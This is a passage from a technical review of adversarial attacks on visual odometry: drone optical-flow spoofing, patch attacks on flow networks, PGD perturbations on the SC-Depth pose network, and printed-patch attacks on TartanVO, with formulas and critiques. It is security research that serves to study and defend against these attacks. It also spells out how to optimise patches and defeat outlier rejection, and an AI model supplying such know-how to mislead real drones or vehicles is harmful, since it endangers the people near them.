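As a defence, Davidson and colleagues proposed using RANSAC to combine the features, and also a weighted version that they found more robust. In the same example, RANSAC would keep the larger group, the 60% on the real floor, and the drone would stay put. If the grid supplied 60% of the features, RANSAC would keep those instead, and the drone would follow the grid at the full 0.5 m/s rather than the 0.3 m/s that averaging would give.

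Autopilot developers did not adopt the defence. In 2024, *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, by Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, found no countermeasure against this kind of attack in ArduPilot, PX4 or Paparazzi, the most popular open-source autopilots. They attribute developers' reluctance to the defence's assumption that an attacker controls only part of the view, which is false if the projection covers all of it.

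They also estimated how many vehicles are exposed, using 30,059 flight logs recorded between 2016 and 2023. About 10% of the vehicles used optical flow, and only 0.64% met every condition for the attack. Nearly all the logs came from PX4 users, who upload them voluntarily, so the figure may not hold for small indoor drones that depend on flow. *Assessing UAV Sensor Spoofing* (Srimoungchanh, Morris and Davidson, 2024) examined vehicles that do use the spoofed sensor, and concluded that an attacker who controls any one of the sensors behind a drone's position estimate can control the drone, even when its satellite positioning is not spoofed.

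Few researchers followed up on the 2016 attack in the years right after it. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 71 papers on spoofing the sensors of robotic vehicles. Its table lists only one attack that falsifies a vehicle's velocity through its camera, using projected light. The other camera attacks make a vehicle misjudge objects or lane markings.

### From image motion to camera motion

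A downward camera over a flat floor is a special case, because the whole floor is at about the same distance. For a camera that looks ahead, the flow at a pixel depends on the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Let $x$ and $y$ be the pixel's position relative to the image centre, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $Z$ the depth of the point. Between two frames the camera moves by $(t_x, t_y, t_z)$ to the right, down and forward, and turns by small angles $\omega_x$ (pitch), $\omega_y$ (yaw) and $\omega_z$ (roll), in radians. The flow is then

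$$u = \frac{x\,t_z - f\,t_x}{Z} + \frac{xy}{f}\,\omega_x - \left(f + \frac{x^2}{f}\right)\omega_y + y\,\omega_z$$

$$v = \frac{y\,t_z - f\,t_y}{Z} + \left(f + \frac{y^2}{f}\right)\omega_x - \frac{xy}{f}\,\omega_y - x\,\omega_z$$

Depth affects only the part of the image motion caused by translation. Suppose the warehouse drone, which moves 3.3 cm per frame, flies sideways with a camera whose focal length is 381 pixels. A shelf 2 m away shifts by 6.3 pixels in the image, and a wall 50 m away shifts by a quarter of a pixel. A yaw of 0.1° shifts both by about two thirds of a pixel near the image centre. The far wall's flow therefore comes mostly from rotation, while the shelf provides most of the information about translation. False flow on distant background mainly corrupts the rotation estimate, and the previous section showed that rotation errors cause the fastest drift.

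The depths are usually unknown, so a fit has to work around them. The translation part of the flow at pixel $i$ always points along the vector $a_i = (x\,t_z - f\,t_x,\; y\,t_z - f\,t_y)$, and depth changes only its length. The flow at right angles to $a_i$ must therefore come from rotation. Write $F_i$ for the measured flow, $B_i\omega$ for the rotational part of the equations and $a_i^{\perp}$ for $a_i$ turned by 90°. The pose is the combination of rotation and direction of travel that leaves the least unexplained flow:

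$$\min_{t,\,\omega} \sum_i \frac{\left(a_i^{\perp} \cdot (F_i - B_i\omega)\right)^2}{\lVert a_i \rVert^2}$$

Each pixel contributes one equation. There are five unknowns, three for rotation and two for the direction of travel. RANSAC likewise draws five matches for two views from a calibrated camera.

Whether false flow biases the pose estimate depends on its direction. If the drone flies sideways past a screen whose pattern drifts horizontally, the false motion is parallel to $a_i$, and the fit can match it by placing the screen nearer or farther away than it is. No depth matches a vertical drift, so that drift biases the pose estimate. When the drone flies straight ahead, $a_i$ points outward from the image centre. Horizontal drift on a screen directly to the left or right of the centre then looks like a change of depth, but the same drift on a screen above or below the centre biases the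 pose.

### One unknown, with and without outliers

The effect of a patch is easiest to calculate when yaw is the only unknown, as for a camera on a tripod that can turn but not move. Near the image centre the equations reduce to $u = -f\omega_y$, and least squares gives the average flow divided by the focal length:

$$\hat\omega_y = -\frac{1}{f}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

An image 640 pixels wide with an 80° horizontal field of view has a focal length of $320/\tan 40° \approx 381$ pixels. Suppose the camera is still and a patch covering 22% of the image produces 2 pixels of false horizontal flow. The average flow across the image shifts by 0.44 pixels, which corresponds to a yaw error of about 0.066° per frame. If the same bias occurred on a straight flight at 5 m/s and 30 frames per second, the estimated path would be about 7 m to the side of the true path after 45 m.

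The calculation drops the $x^2/f$ term, which is large at the edges of such a wide view. With that term included, the error depends on the patch's position. A full-height strip covering 22% of the image causes an error of 0.043° per frame if it is in the middle and 0.061° if it is at the left or right edge, because the same yaw moves pixels farther at the edges and least squares gives those pixels more weight.

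A fit that discards outliers behaves quite differently. The table again uses the simple version with 2 pixels of false flow, under the assumption that all points outside the patch are correct.

| Share of trusted points on the patch | Yaw error, plain least squares | Yaw error, outliers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.066° | 0° |
| 45% | 0.135° | 0° |
| 55% | 0.165° | 0.300° |

If the attacker supplies less than half of the points and the rest are correct, the filter removes the error completely. Above half, it discards the real scene, and the error is larger than with no filter. Outlier rejection therefore protects the estimate only while correct points outnumber the attacker's. The attacker can succeed with less than half of the points when some of the others are also wrong, because RANSAC keeps the largest group that agrees. If a third of the points are on passing people or are mismatches,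 a patch that supplies 35% of the points can outnumber a static scene that supplies 32%.

An image region's influence on the motion estimate depends on how many points the software uses from it, which the region's size may not reflect. A feature-based system that finds 30 corners on a bare wall and 50 on a small poster gets five eighths of its points from the poster, even if the poster fills only a tenth of the image.

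False motion can also be too small for the filter to catch. Suppose the filter accepts every point within one pixel of the candidate motion, and the patch moves by 0.9 pixels per frame. All the patch's points pass, and the final average over the accepted points is wrong by 0.2 pixels, or 0.030° of yaw. Over the 45 m flight, this would still add up to about 3 m. Rejecting outliers limits the size of the error in each frame, but a small error of constant sign can pass the filter in every frame.

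### TartanVO's two stages

TartanVO has no outlier filter of this kind. Wang and colleagues used PWC-Net for its first stage, a published flow network that estimates motion on a small copy of the image and then refines it at higher resolutions. The second stage is a modified ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, which takes in the flow field at a quarter of the image's width and height. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, it receives 19,200 flow vectors, whether or not they are consistent with one another.

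The two extra input channels that describe the lens contain $x/f$ and $y/f$ for each pixel, the same quantities that appear in the flow equations. With them, the network has everything a geometric fit would need, but it is doubtful that it computes anything like that fit. When Wang and colleagues trained the pose stage on footage from a single type of camera, the channels made almost no difference, lowering the test loss only from 0.0744 to 0.0714. They concluded that the network had learned a procedure very different from the geometric one, which cannot work without the lens data. When the training footage imitated many lenses, the channels reduced the test loss from 0.1999 to 0.0723.

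A geometric fit can test for outliers because it has an equation for each pixel. Given a pose, it can calculate the flow that pose implies, compare it with the measured flow and drop the pixels where the two differ too much. TartanVO's pose stage never calculates an implied flow. It passes the whole measured flow field through a series of learned filters and outputs the pose, so there is no per-pixel error to compare with a threshold.

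The training also gives little reason to expect that the pose stage learned to discount a region under an attacker's control. Wang and colleagues first trained the pose stage alone for 100,000 steps on the simulator's exact flow, then both stages together for 50,000 steps with the loss

$$L = \lambda L_f + L_p,$$

where $L_f$ is the error of the flow and $L_p$ that of the pose. The pose stage therefore met flow errors only in the second phase, and those were PWC-Net's ordinary mistakes on simulated footage. None of them came from someone trying to mislead it.

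Because the flow is dense, a patch covering 22% of the image supplies 22% of the vectors, provided that it alters the flow only inside its borders. Rich texture does not increase that share, whereas in a feature-based system it would give the patch extra features.

### Patches against the flow stage

That proviso fails for some flow networks. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) optimised circular patches to reverse the estimated flow and pasted them into driving images from KITTI. They measured the average end-point error, the distance in pixels between the estimated and true flow vectors. For FlowNetC, an older design that compresses the image heavily and then expands it, a patch covering 0.5% of the image raised the error from 14.6 to 40.3 pixels, and one covering 4.8% raised it to 95.3. The damage could spread to half the image. PWC-Net was far more resistant.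 The largest patch raised its error from 11.0 to 12.5 pixels, and most of the damage stayed within the patch. A single patch optimised on two networks barely changed the errors of two classical flow methods.

For ego-motion, FlowNetC's result means that a tiny patch might corrupt half of the flow vectors and so come close to the majority condition. But the corrupted flow was noisy. Errors that point in many directions partly cancel in a least-squares fit, and they do not form one large consistent group that RANSAC could select. End-point error does not measure the direction of errors, so a network with an error of 95 pixels could conceivably yield a better pose than one whose error is 2 pixels to the left across a fifth of the image.

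PWC-Net's result is encouraging for TartanVO, but it is weak evidence because Ranjan and colleagues placed the patch at random in each image, and an attacker can choose where to hang a poster. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) repeated the procedure with the patch at each point of a coarse grid and found that the damage depends heavily on the image and the position. PWC-Net and RAFT, a newer flow network, were also sometimes very sensitive, especially where the true flow was large. The paper attributes the attacks to the aperture problem. Through a small window, a repetitive or striped pattern can look the same after different motions, so the correct match is ambiguous.

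Ranjan and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could stick a patch on a car's windscreen, where it doesn't move relative to the camera. This would cause an odometry error even without fooling the flow network, because a perfect flow method would correctly report zero motion for the patch even when the car is moving. In the yaw-only fit, a patch covering 4.8% of the view makes every turn look 4.8% smaller. A fit that discards outliers would remove the patch's points whenever the car turns fast enough for the difference between their motion and that of the rest of the image to exceed the filter's threshold.

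Ranjan and colleagues did not convert any of their flow errors into pose errors. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked the flow stage alone and measured the pose error, so the effect of false flow on the motion estimate still has to be worked out with calculations like the ones above. The 2022 patch attack on TartanVO optimised the patch through both stages at once, with the error in the camera's motion as its objective, so it did not isolate this effect.

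## Altered pixels against pose networks, 2022

A pose network has no separate flow stage, so an attacker with its weights can backpropagate an error in the estimated motion directly to the pixels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (2022), Chawla, Varma and colleagues used this method to make changes too faint to notice, and they describe their study as the first attack on pose networks.

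The attack targeted SC-Depth, whose pose and depth networks learn together from unlabelled video. The model used its developers' published weights, trained on KITTI sequences 00 to 08, and was attacked on sequences 09 (1,591 images) and 10 (1,201 images). The attack method was PGD, at strengths from 0.25 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each step changed every pixel by one grey level, and the number of steps increased with the strength, from one at 0.25 to five at 4 and 20 at 16.

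Software usually stores images in whole grey levels, which erases a change of a quarter of a level, so the lowest strength matters only to someone who can alter the network's input directly. The attack also uses only five steps, and an attacker with full access to the model could probably cause larger errors than those below by taking more and finer steps.

### One untargeted and three targeted objectives

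The untargeted attack raises the loss that the networks learned to lower:

$$L = w_1 L_P + w_2 L_S + w_3 L_G$$

$L_P$ measures the mismatch between real and warped images. The smoothness term $L_S$ penalises depth that changes abruptly where the image does not, and $L_G$ measures the disagreement between depths. Bian and colleagues trained SC-Depth with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.5 on $L_P$, $L_S$ and $L_G$. The attacker does not need to know the true motion, because the images are compared with each other.

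Raising this loss is an indirect way to attack the pose estimate, because the loss also rises when the depth estimate gets worse. It can even rise when the outputs of both networks are unchanged. For example, if the perturbation brightens some pixels in one image and darkens the matching pixels in the other, the warped image fits worse. Part of the perturbation may therefore have no effect on the estimated motion.

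The targeted attacks use the pose directly. Chawla and colleagues take the network's own output $T$ on the clean pair, alter it to make a target $T_{tgt}$, and measure the gap between the two as

$$T_{rel} = T^{-1}\,T_{tgt},$$

with rotation part $R_{rel}$ and translation part $t_{rel}$. They chose three targets:

- Reversed yaw keeps everything else and changes the sign of the turn. The loss is the angle of the remaining rotation, $\arccos\big((\operatorname{tr} R_{rel} - 1)/2\big)$.
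- Backward motion changes the sign of the forward translation. The loss is the length of $t_{rel}$.
- Inverted pose replaces $T$ with $T^{-1}$, the correct answer if the two images had arrived in the opposite order. The loss is the sum of the angle and the length.

If the first attack succeeded perfectly in every frame, the estimated route would be close to a mirror image of the true one, and on a straight road the estimate would not change.

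### What happened to the error

At strength 16, the untargeted attack multiplied the translation error by 2.5 on sequence 09 and 3.19 on sequence 10, and the rotation error by 3.11 and 3.29. The reversed-yaw attack did far more damage at strength 4. The inverted-pose attack raised the rotation error more than the untargeted attack did, but the translation error less. The backward-motion attack did less damage on every measure except rotation on sequence 09. The table gives the average relative pose error under attack, divided by the clean error.

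| Attack | Strength | Seq. 09, translation | Seq. 09, rotation | Seq. 10, translation | Seq. 10, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed yaw | 1 | 1.22 | 5.07 | 2.36 | 4.74 |
| Reversed yaw | 2 | 3.73 | 9.72 | 3.51 | 9.37 |
| Reversed yaw | 4 | 4.83 | 18.46 | 5.75 | 17.83 |
| Backward motion | 1 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Backward motion | 2 | 1.16 | 2.12 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Backward motion | 4 | 2.16 | 3.65 | 2.30 | 3.16 |
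| Inverted pose | 1 | 1.24 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 2.29 |
| Inverted pose | 2 | 1.20 | 4.63 | 2.17 | 4.18 |
| Inverted pose | 4 | 1.51 | 8.35 | 3.07 | 7.75 |

Converting these ratios to absolute errors requires a baseline. *Visual Odometry Revisited* (2019) lists per-frame errors for SC-SfMLearner, the earlier version of SC-Depth. They are 0.095 m and 0.102° on sequence 09, and 0.105 m and 0.107° on sequence 10. If the attacked model started from similar values, reversed yaw at strength 4 produced a rotation error of about 1.9° per frame, compared with the constant bias of 0.1° in the earlier drift calculations.

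Chawla and colleagues report no absolute trajectory error, so the evidence about the whole path comes from plots. Reversed yaw put loops into the estimated route even at strength 1, and at 2 and 4 the route no longer resembled the road. The backward-motion attack barely changed the route's shape at strength 1 but changed it strongly at higher strengths. At strength 1, inverted pose distorted the route more than the backward-motion attack but less than reversed yaw.

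The large rotation errors cast doubt on whether the yaw reversed. An exact reversal causes an error of twice the true turn, so an average error of 1.9° would require the car to turn by an average of 0.95° per frame. Over sequence 10, that adds up to more than three full circles, which is hard to reconcile with an open route with a limited number of bends. The network must have overshot the target, unless its clean error was well below SC-SfMLearner's.

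The printed formulas add to the doubt, because the update rule raises the loss at every step, while the targeted losses measure a distance to the target, which an attack has to lower. This may be only a notation error. If the experiments did increase that distance, they exaggerated the car's turns instead of reversing them, which would also produce large rotation errors and loops. The network was badly wrong in either case, but the relative pose error compares its output with the true motion, so it does not measure how close the output came to the attacker's target. Counting the frames in which the yaw changed sign would have shown whether the attack reversed the turns.

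### Why driving backwards is harder to fake

The car covers about 1.1 m per frame on sequence 09 and 0.8 m on sequence 10, so completely reversing the estimated motion would cause errors of about 2.1 m and 1.5 m. With the SC-SfMLearner baseline, the backward-motion attack at strength 4 caused errors of about 0.2 m on each. The network still output forward motion in most frames.

One possible reason is that pose networks do badly on motions unlike those in their training data. *Towards Better Generalization* (2020) kept only every fourth frame of KITTI sequence 09, so that the car seemed to move four times as fast. SC-SfMLearner's translation error rose from 7.6% of the distance to 59.3%. KITTI's cars hardly ever reverse, so the attacked network might be unable to output backward motion.

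That explanation is doubtful because Bian and colleagues computed their training loss in both directions between neighbouring frames, so the pose network saw backward motion as often as forward motion. The size of the requested change may be a better explanation. To fake backward motion, the perturbation has to counteract the outward spread of the whole scene, including the road close to the car, which moves a long way between frames. Reversing a gentle turn takes a shift of only a few pixels.

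The failure to reverse the car matters less to an attacker who wants drift, because the same attack multiplied the rotation error by 3.65 and 3.16, to roughly 0.35° per frame. If a third of that error had a constant sign, it would exceed the 0.1° bias that moved the estimated end point by 10 m over a 45 m flight.

### Rotation and translation move together

Attacks on either rotation or translation damaged the estimate of the other. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network learned features that relate the two. This is plausible, since the same final layers compute all six numbers from the same image features. The link also has a basis in geometry, because a small yaw and a small sideways step shift distant and nearby points in similar ways, and a network that confuses them would misestimate both.

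The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, though. The backward-motion loss depends only on translation, so it doesn't penalize changes to the rotation. Adding such a penalty would show whether an attacker can change the translation alone.

The evaluation itself might partly explain the effect of reversed yaw on translation. For most single-camera methods, *Visual Odometry Revisited* rescales the estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the error. Chawla and colleagues do not state whether they did the same. If they did, rescaling may have shrunk a path full of false loops, making every step look too short even where the network estimated it well. On sequence 09, a scale 40% too small would by itself give an error of about 0.43 m per frame, close to the 0.46 m that the ratio of 4.83 implies. Rotation errors do not depend on scale, so the backward-motion attack's damage to rotation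 is firmer evidence of coupling.

### Two versions of every frame

Chawla and colleagues define the perturbation as a function of the image pair, with six colour channels, three for each image, so each pair gets its own perturbation. Their test of the depth network confirms this. Each attacked pair produced two altered images and they had to choose one, so they used the first image of each pair and added the second only for the last pair.

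A camera, however, delivers each frame once. Odometry software uses frame 100 as the second image of one pair and the first image of the next. In the experiment, the network received frame 100 with a different perturbation in each pair. An attacker who alters the video on its way from the camera cannot do that. They would have to change the images inside the software, after it has formed the pairs, and someone with that access could usually overwrite the six output numbers directly.

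With one perturbation per frame, the attacker has about half as many values to choose, and each perturbation affects two motion estimates. The two errors may also cancel, as the errors from misplaced landmarks did for Olson and colleagues' rover. A steady yaw bias would need the scene's apparent shift to grow with every frame, and a cap of four grey levels limits that growth. Networks can also respond to perturbations in ways that do not resemble a shift of the scene, so it is hard to predict how much weaker the attack would be. An experiment that optimised one perturbation per frame over a whole route would measure the difference.

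Timing is another obstacle for an attacker on a live video feed, because the gradient for a pair of frames depends on both images. The attacker must either delay each frame until the next one arrives or perturb it without knowing the next one.

An attacker who controls the feed could use a cruder method and drop three of every four frames, which requires no gradients or knowledge of the network. The 59.3% error for SC-SfMLearner suggests that this would ruin the estimate. Dropped frames are easier to notice than a subtle perturbation because software can check the frame times, so the perturbation is worth the effort only when the attacker wants the video to look normal.

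The damage also depends on how the system uses the pose. In the SLAM system that Bian and colleagues built from SC-Depth and ORB-SLAM2, the predicted pose is only a starting value. ORB-SLAM2 uses it to choose where to search for each map point in the new image, and bundle adjustment computes the final pose from the matches. A yaw error of 1.9° would shift those search regions by about 24 pixels in KITTI's full-size images. The system might recover, or it might find too few matches to continue. Chawla and colleagues tested their attacks only on the path formed by chaining the network's raw pose predictions.

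### Attacked images in other networks

Chawla and colleagues found that, at strength 4, images made to fool either SC-Depth's depth network or its pose network had almost no effect on the other, although the two train on the same video with the same loss. Images made to fool the pose network multiplied the depth network's error by 1.03 or 1.04. Images made to push the depth network towards a horizontally or vertically flipped depth map multiplied the pose network's translation error by at most 1.04 and its rotation error by at most 1.02.

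They conclude that access to one of the two networks does not endanger the other. The result holds for perturbations aimed at a single network, but they did not test an attack on both at once. The tests also include no random perturbation for comparison, so the small rises may be no more than any noise of that size would cause. The depth attacks have the advantage of giving each frame a single altered version, but their objective ignored pose, so they don't show how well a pose attack would work under that restriction.

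Another pose network is more useful to an attacker who lacks the target's weights. Chawla and colleagues took images altered to attack SC-Depth, again at strength 4, and ran them through two other models. G2S is a convolutional network like SC-Depth, but it learns scale from satellite positioning and has no term for depth consistency. MT-SfMLearner uses a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another from the first layer on.

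Only the targeted perturbations transferred to the two models, where they increased drift without badly distorting the shape of the path. This fits the guess that much of the untargeted attack acts on things other than the pose, though its weaker effect on SC-Depth itself would also explain the result.

These results are plotted paths without error figures, so the size of the added drift is uncertain. The three models are also similar, since all of them learn from driving video by warping one frame into another, and G2S and MT-SfMLearner come from the same laboratory as the attack. It is unclear whether the attack would transfer to a network trained differently, such as TartanVO's pose stage.

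### Later tests of pose networks

A year later, in *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion* (2023), Chawla, Varma and colleagues from the same group attacked pairs of depth and pose networks built either as convolutional networks or as transformers, again by raising the training loss. On DDAD, a driving dataset from the United States and Japan, the depth error at strength 16 rose from 13.3 to 22.4 for the convolutional pair and from 13.2 to 18.4 for the transformers. They measured pose only on clean images, so the greater robustness of transformers in that study applies only to depth. On clean images, the transformer had a lower translation error than the convolutional network on sequence 09 (7.0% against 10.4%) but a higher one on sequence 10 (9.0% against 7.8%).

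Most other researchers changed the target, the sensor or where the attack was placed. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) described the pixel attack as an attack on single image pairs, and instead optimised one patch for all the frames of a route. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) targets the learned feature detector inside a SLAM system, and *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) uses printed backgrounds against models that estimate camera poses from several views. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Deep LiDAR Odometry*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the gradient method to networks that estimate motion from successive laser scans.

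Two further studies use similar terms but address different tasks. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) detects attacks on a network that estimates one spacecraft's pose relative to another during an approach, a task that does not involve chaining frame-to-frame motions. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) attacks a system that finds known points in an image and solves for the camera's position from them. Because the solver normally blocks gradients, the attack replaces it with a differentiable version to maximise the position error directly.

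The 18-fold rise in rotation error was measured on isolated image pairs. No later study appears to have repeated the pixel attack on a two-frame pose network with a single perturbation per frame and measured the resulting path.

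## A patch in the scene against a learned odometry model, 2022

Unlike the pixel attack, which gave each pair of frames its own perturbation, a poster has one pattern that the camera sees from every point along the route. In July 2022, Nemcovsky and colleagues at the Technion in Israel posted a paper on an attack of this kind against TartanVO, a flow-based model. To their knowledge, it was the first such attack on a learned odometry model. The patch is passive (it hangs still on a wall), so it can do harm only by causing false flow or by misleading the network that turns flow into a pose.

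### Drawing one patch into every frame

Optimising a patch means changing it many times and checking the odometry's error after each change. Rendering a realistic scene again for each change would take far too long. Nemcovsky and colleagues therefore rendered every frame only twice, once with a black board on the wall and once with a white one. If $I^0_t$ is the dark version of frame $t$, $I^1_t$ the bright version and $P$ the patch, the attacked frame is

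$$I^P_t = H_t(P) \odot (I^1_t - I^0_t) + I^0_t .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $H_t$ is the homography that maps the flat patch to its place in frame $t$. A homography between two planes has eight unknowns, and each point known in both planes gives two equations, so the four corners of the board determine it. The dark and bright frames are identical outside the board, so the formula does not change those pixels.

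The two reference images record how the lighting and the board's material affect brightness. Suppose a pixel on the board has a brightness of 0.05 when the board is black and 0.65 when it is white, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch value of 0.5 then gives a brightness of 0.35. If the same spot is in shade and ranges only from 0.02 to 0.20, the same patch value gives 0.11. Patch values are limited to between 0 and 1, so the patch can never appear darker than a real black board or brighter than a real white one at the same spot in the frame.

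The formula is also easy to differentiate. A pixel's brightness changes by $I^1_t - I^0_t$ for each unit of change in the patch, so the gradient of the odometry error flows back through every frame to the same patch. Each point on the patch receives gradients from all the frames that show it, and these may have opposite signs, some pushing the point lighter and others darker. The formula does not model the limited range of colours a printer can produce.

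### A loss for the whole path

The attack tries to increase the distance between the estimated and the true end point when both paths start from the same pose. Take a route with $N$ steps between frames. Let $\hat p_{i,l}$ be the estimated displacement over the $l$ steps that start at frame $i$, obtained by multiplying the estimated relative poses together, and let $p_{i,l}$ be the true one. The error over that stretch is

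$$e(i,l) = \lVert \hat p_{i,l} - p_{i,l} \rVert ,$$

and the quantity that Nemcovsky and colleagues report is $e(0,N)$, averaged over the test routes and given as a percentage of the distance travelled. This suits an attack on odometry better than a loss on single pairs of frames, because the optimiser gets little credit for errors that cancel along the path.

They did not train the patch on the end point alone. Their first training loss adds up the errors of all the partial paths that begin at the first frame:

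$$L_{\text{start}} = \sum_{l=1}^{N} e(0,l)$$

The second uses every partial path, wherever it begins, and averages over the paths of each length:

$$L_{\text{all}} = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N-l+1} \sum_{i=0}^{N-l} e(i,l)$$

A route of 60 frames has 59 steps, so $L_{\text{start}}$ contains 59 partial paths and $L_{\text{all}}$ contains 1,770. Under $L_{\text{start}}$, the first step belongs to all 59 partial paths and the last step to only one, so the optimiser gains most from errors at the beginning. Under $L_{\text{all}}$, when each path is counted by its weight, the middle step has a total weight of about 41, and the first and last steps have about 4.7 each.

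The second loss, $L_{\text{all}}$, probably works better on new routes because the simulated routes began at only ten points, with ten routes from each. With $L_{\text{start}}$, every partial path in the training set begins at one of those points, and the early views from them dominate. A new route begins somewhere else. $L_{\text{all}}$ treats each frame as a possible beginning, so the patch has to cause drift from many positions and headings. Nemcovsky and colleagues explain the difference by noting that $L_{\text{all}}$ includes partial paths that may not matter to the full path of the training routes. Both explanations fit their results, in which $L_{\text{start}}$ gave the stronger patches on the training routes and $L_{\text{all}}$ gave the stronger ones on unseen routes, in simulation and on recorded flights.

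The attack optimises the patch with PGD, starting from random noise and with no limit on the size of the change. For a universal patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues add up the gradients from all the training routes before each step. After 100 steps, the program returns whichever version of the patch had the highest loss on the evaluation routes.

The computation is manageable. With 80 training routes of 59 frame pairs each, 100 steps require about 470,000 runs of TartanVO. Wang and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per run on a GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016. At that speed, the runs would take about five hours, not counting the time for the gradients and the evaluation routes.

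### Simulated flights towards a building

The simulation, built in the 3D modelling program Blender, showed an urban scene with a square board 30 m wide on the side of a building, which Nemcovsky and colleagues compare to a large advertising board. The drone flew at 5 m/s and filmed 60 frames at 30 frames a second, so each of the 100 routes was about 10 m long. The ten starting points lay on a ring about 50 m in front of the board, and each route turned at its own small, constant rate. The camera had an 80° field of view and a resolution of 640 by 448 pixels. The board filled 18% of the image at the start and 27% at the end, with a mean of 22.2%.

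On these routes TartanVO's clean error was about 26% of the distance travelled, or 2.6 m. A patch optimised for a single route raised it to 103%. One universal patch for all 100 routes raised the error to 80% on those same routes.

The researchers used cross-validation to test the attack on unseen routes. They split the routes into ten groups by starting point, trained patches on eight groups, chose the best patch on the ninth and tested it on the tenth, then rotated the groups. The mean error on the test routes was 61%, or 2.37 times the clean error. The patches therefore added about 35 percentage points of error at new starting points, about two thirds of the 54 points that the universal patch added on its own training routes.

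"Unseen" has a narrow meaning in this experiment, because the building, board, camera and speed were the same in training and testing, and the starting points on the ring were a little over 5 m apart. The experiment did not test whether a patch optimised for one street would work in another. An attacker would at least need a good model of the scene, or footage of it, to prepare the patch.

Control boards covered in random noise or in shuffled pixels from the universal patch left the error slightly below the clean value. Shuffling keeps the patch's colours, so the extra error that the original patch causes in TartanVO must come from the arrangement of its pixels. The clean baseline was measured with a black board in view, because the researchers used the dark reference images for it. A white board gave a slightly lower error. They did not measure the error with the bare wall in view, so part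 of the clean error could come from a blank surface filling a fifth of the picture.

An odometry system that used the correct length of each step but a random direction would have an error of about 101% after 10 m, because its estimated path would wander close to the start while the drone flew away. The patches optimised for single routes made TartanVO roughly this inaccurate. With the universal patch on unseen routes, TartanVO's estimates still contained some information about the direction of flight.

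### What an error of 61% requires

The position error from a constant yaw error grows as $dbN^2/2$, so these percentages can be converted into an error per frame. With steps of $d = 0.167$ m and $N = 60$ frames, a gap of 6.1 m requires a yaw bias $b$ of 0.020 radians, or about 1.2°, per frame. The heading would then be wrong by about 70° at the end, too much for this small-angle formula to hold exactly, but exact geometry also gives 1.2°. The table's third column gives the constant yaw error that would cause each result by itself. The last column instead assumes that the yaw is perfect and the estimated direction of travel is wrong by a constant angle.

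| Condition after 10 m | Gap at the end | Yaw error per frame | Error in direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.6 m | 0.5° | 15° |
| Universal patch, unseen routes | 6.1 m | 1.2° | 36° |
| Universal patch, training routes | 8.0 m | 1.7° | 47° |
| One patch per route | 10.3 m | 2.3° | 62° |

Errors of this size are unlikely to come from yaw. The drone turned by only about 0.1° per frame. A yaw of 1.2° shifts the whole image by about 8 pixels, and in a plain least-squares fit a patch covering 22% of the image would have to produce about 36 pixels of false flow to imitate it. An error in the direction of travel takes far less false flow. If the drone flies towards a wall 50 m away and the estimated direction is tilted sideways by 36°, the apparent sideways motion is about 10 cm per frame, which shifts the wall by three quarters of a pixel in the image.

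The true motion on the patch was also very small. At that distance, a step of 0.167 m towards the wall moves points at the side edges of the board by about 0.4 pixels, so a false flow of one pixel is larger than the true motion. This may reconcile the result with Ranjan and colleagues' finding that patches barely raised the flow error of PWC-Net, the network TartanVO uses for its first stage. An extra 1.5 pixels of flow error is minor in driving footage with large motions, but it can ruin the estimated direction of travel in front of a distant wall. TartanVO also computes translation and rotation in separate final layers, so an attack can damage one more than the other.

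Nemcovsky and colleagues report only the position gap, so this remains an inference. Reporting the rotational relative pose error would test it. The distinction matters because a heading error keeps adding to the position error after the patch leaves the picture, while an error in the direction of travel stops growing.

### Smaller patches

Nemcovsky and colleagues repeated the test on unseen routes with smaller patterns in the middle of the same board, leaving the margin black.

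| Width of the pattern | Mean coverage | Error on unseen routes | Ratio to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22.2% | 61% | 2.37 |
| 22.5 m | 10.2% | 48% | 1.84 |
| 18.75 m | 7.5% | 31% | 1.20 |

The smaller patterns' coverages are slightly lower than the 12.5% and 8.7% their widths imply. With either set of figures, the effect does not shrink in proportion to the area. Halving the coverage removed about a third of the added error, and the next, smaller cut removed most of the rest. A patch's influence on a least-squares fit would fall steadily as the patch shrank, so TartanVO's pose stage responds in some other way. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

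Even the smallest pattern was almost 19 m wide. A poster 3 m wide and 5 m away would fill as much of the image as the full board did at 50 m, but at the same camera speed its points would move ten times as far in the image between frames, giving TartanVO a much stronger true motion signal. No experiment in the study varied the distance while keeping the coverage fixed.

### Recorded flights and a patch that nobody printed

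The second data set came from a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, flying indoors while a motion-capture system recorded its true path. The researchers marked a 1.92 by 1.24 m rectangle on a flat screen with four ArUco markers, which are printed black-and-white squares that software can locate precisely. The drone flew towards the screen 48 times from 7.2 m away, at about 1 m/s. Each flight lasted 45 frames and covered about 1.56 m. The researchers discarded flights with gaps in the motion-capture data or the marker positions.

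Software drew the adversarial patch into the recorded frames afterwards, so the patch was never on that screen. The software used the markers to find the homography and to estimate how dark and how bright a printed surface would look there. For this estimate, Nemcovsky and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the brightness of the pixels in the marked area, one for black ink and one for white paper, and adjusted the result for uneven lighting. The patches could not have been printed, because the team tested random patches, shuffled patches, universal patches and a separate patch for each flight on the same 48 recordings. When they write that a patch is projected onto the scene, they mean by the homography, not by a projector.

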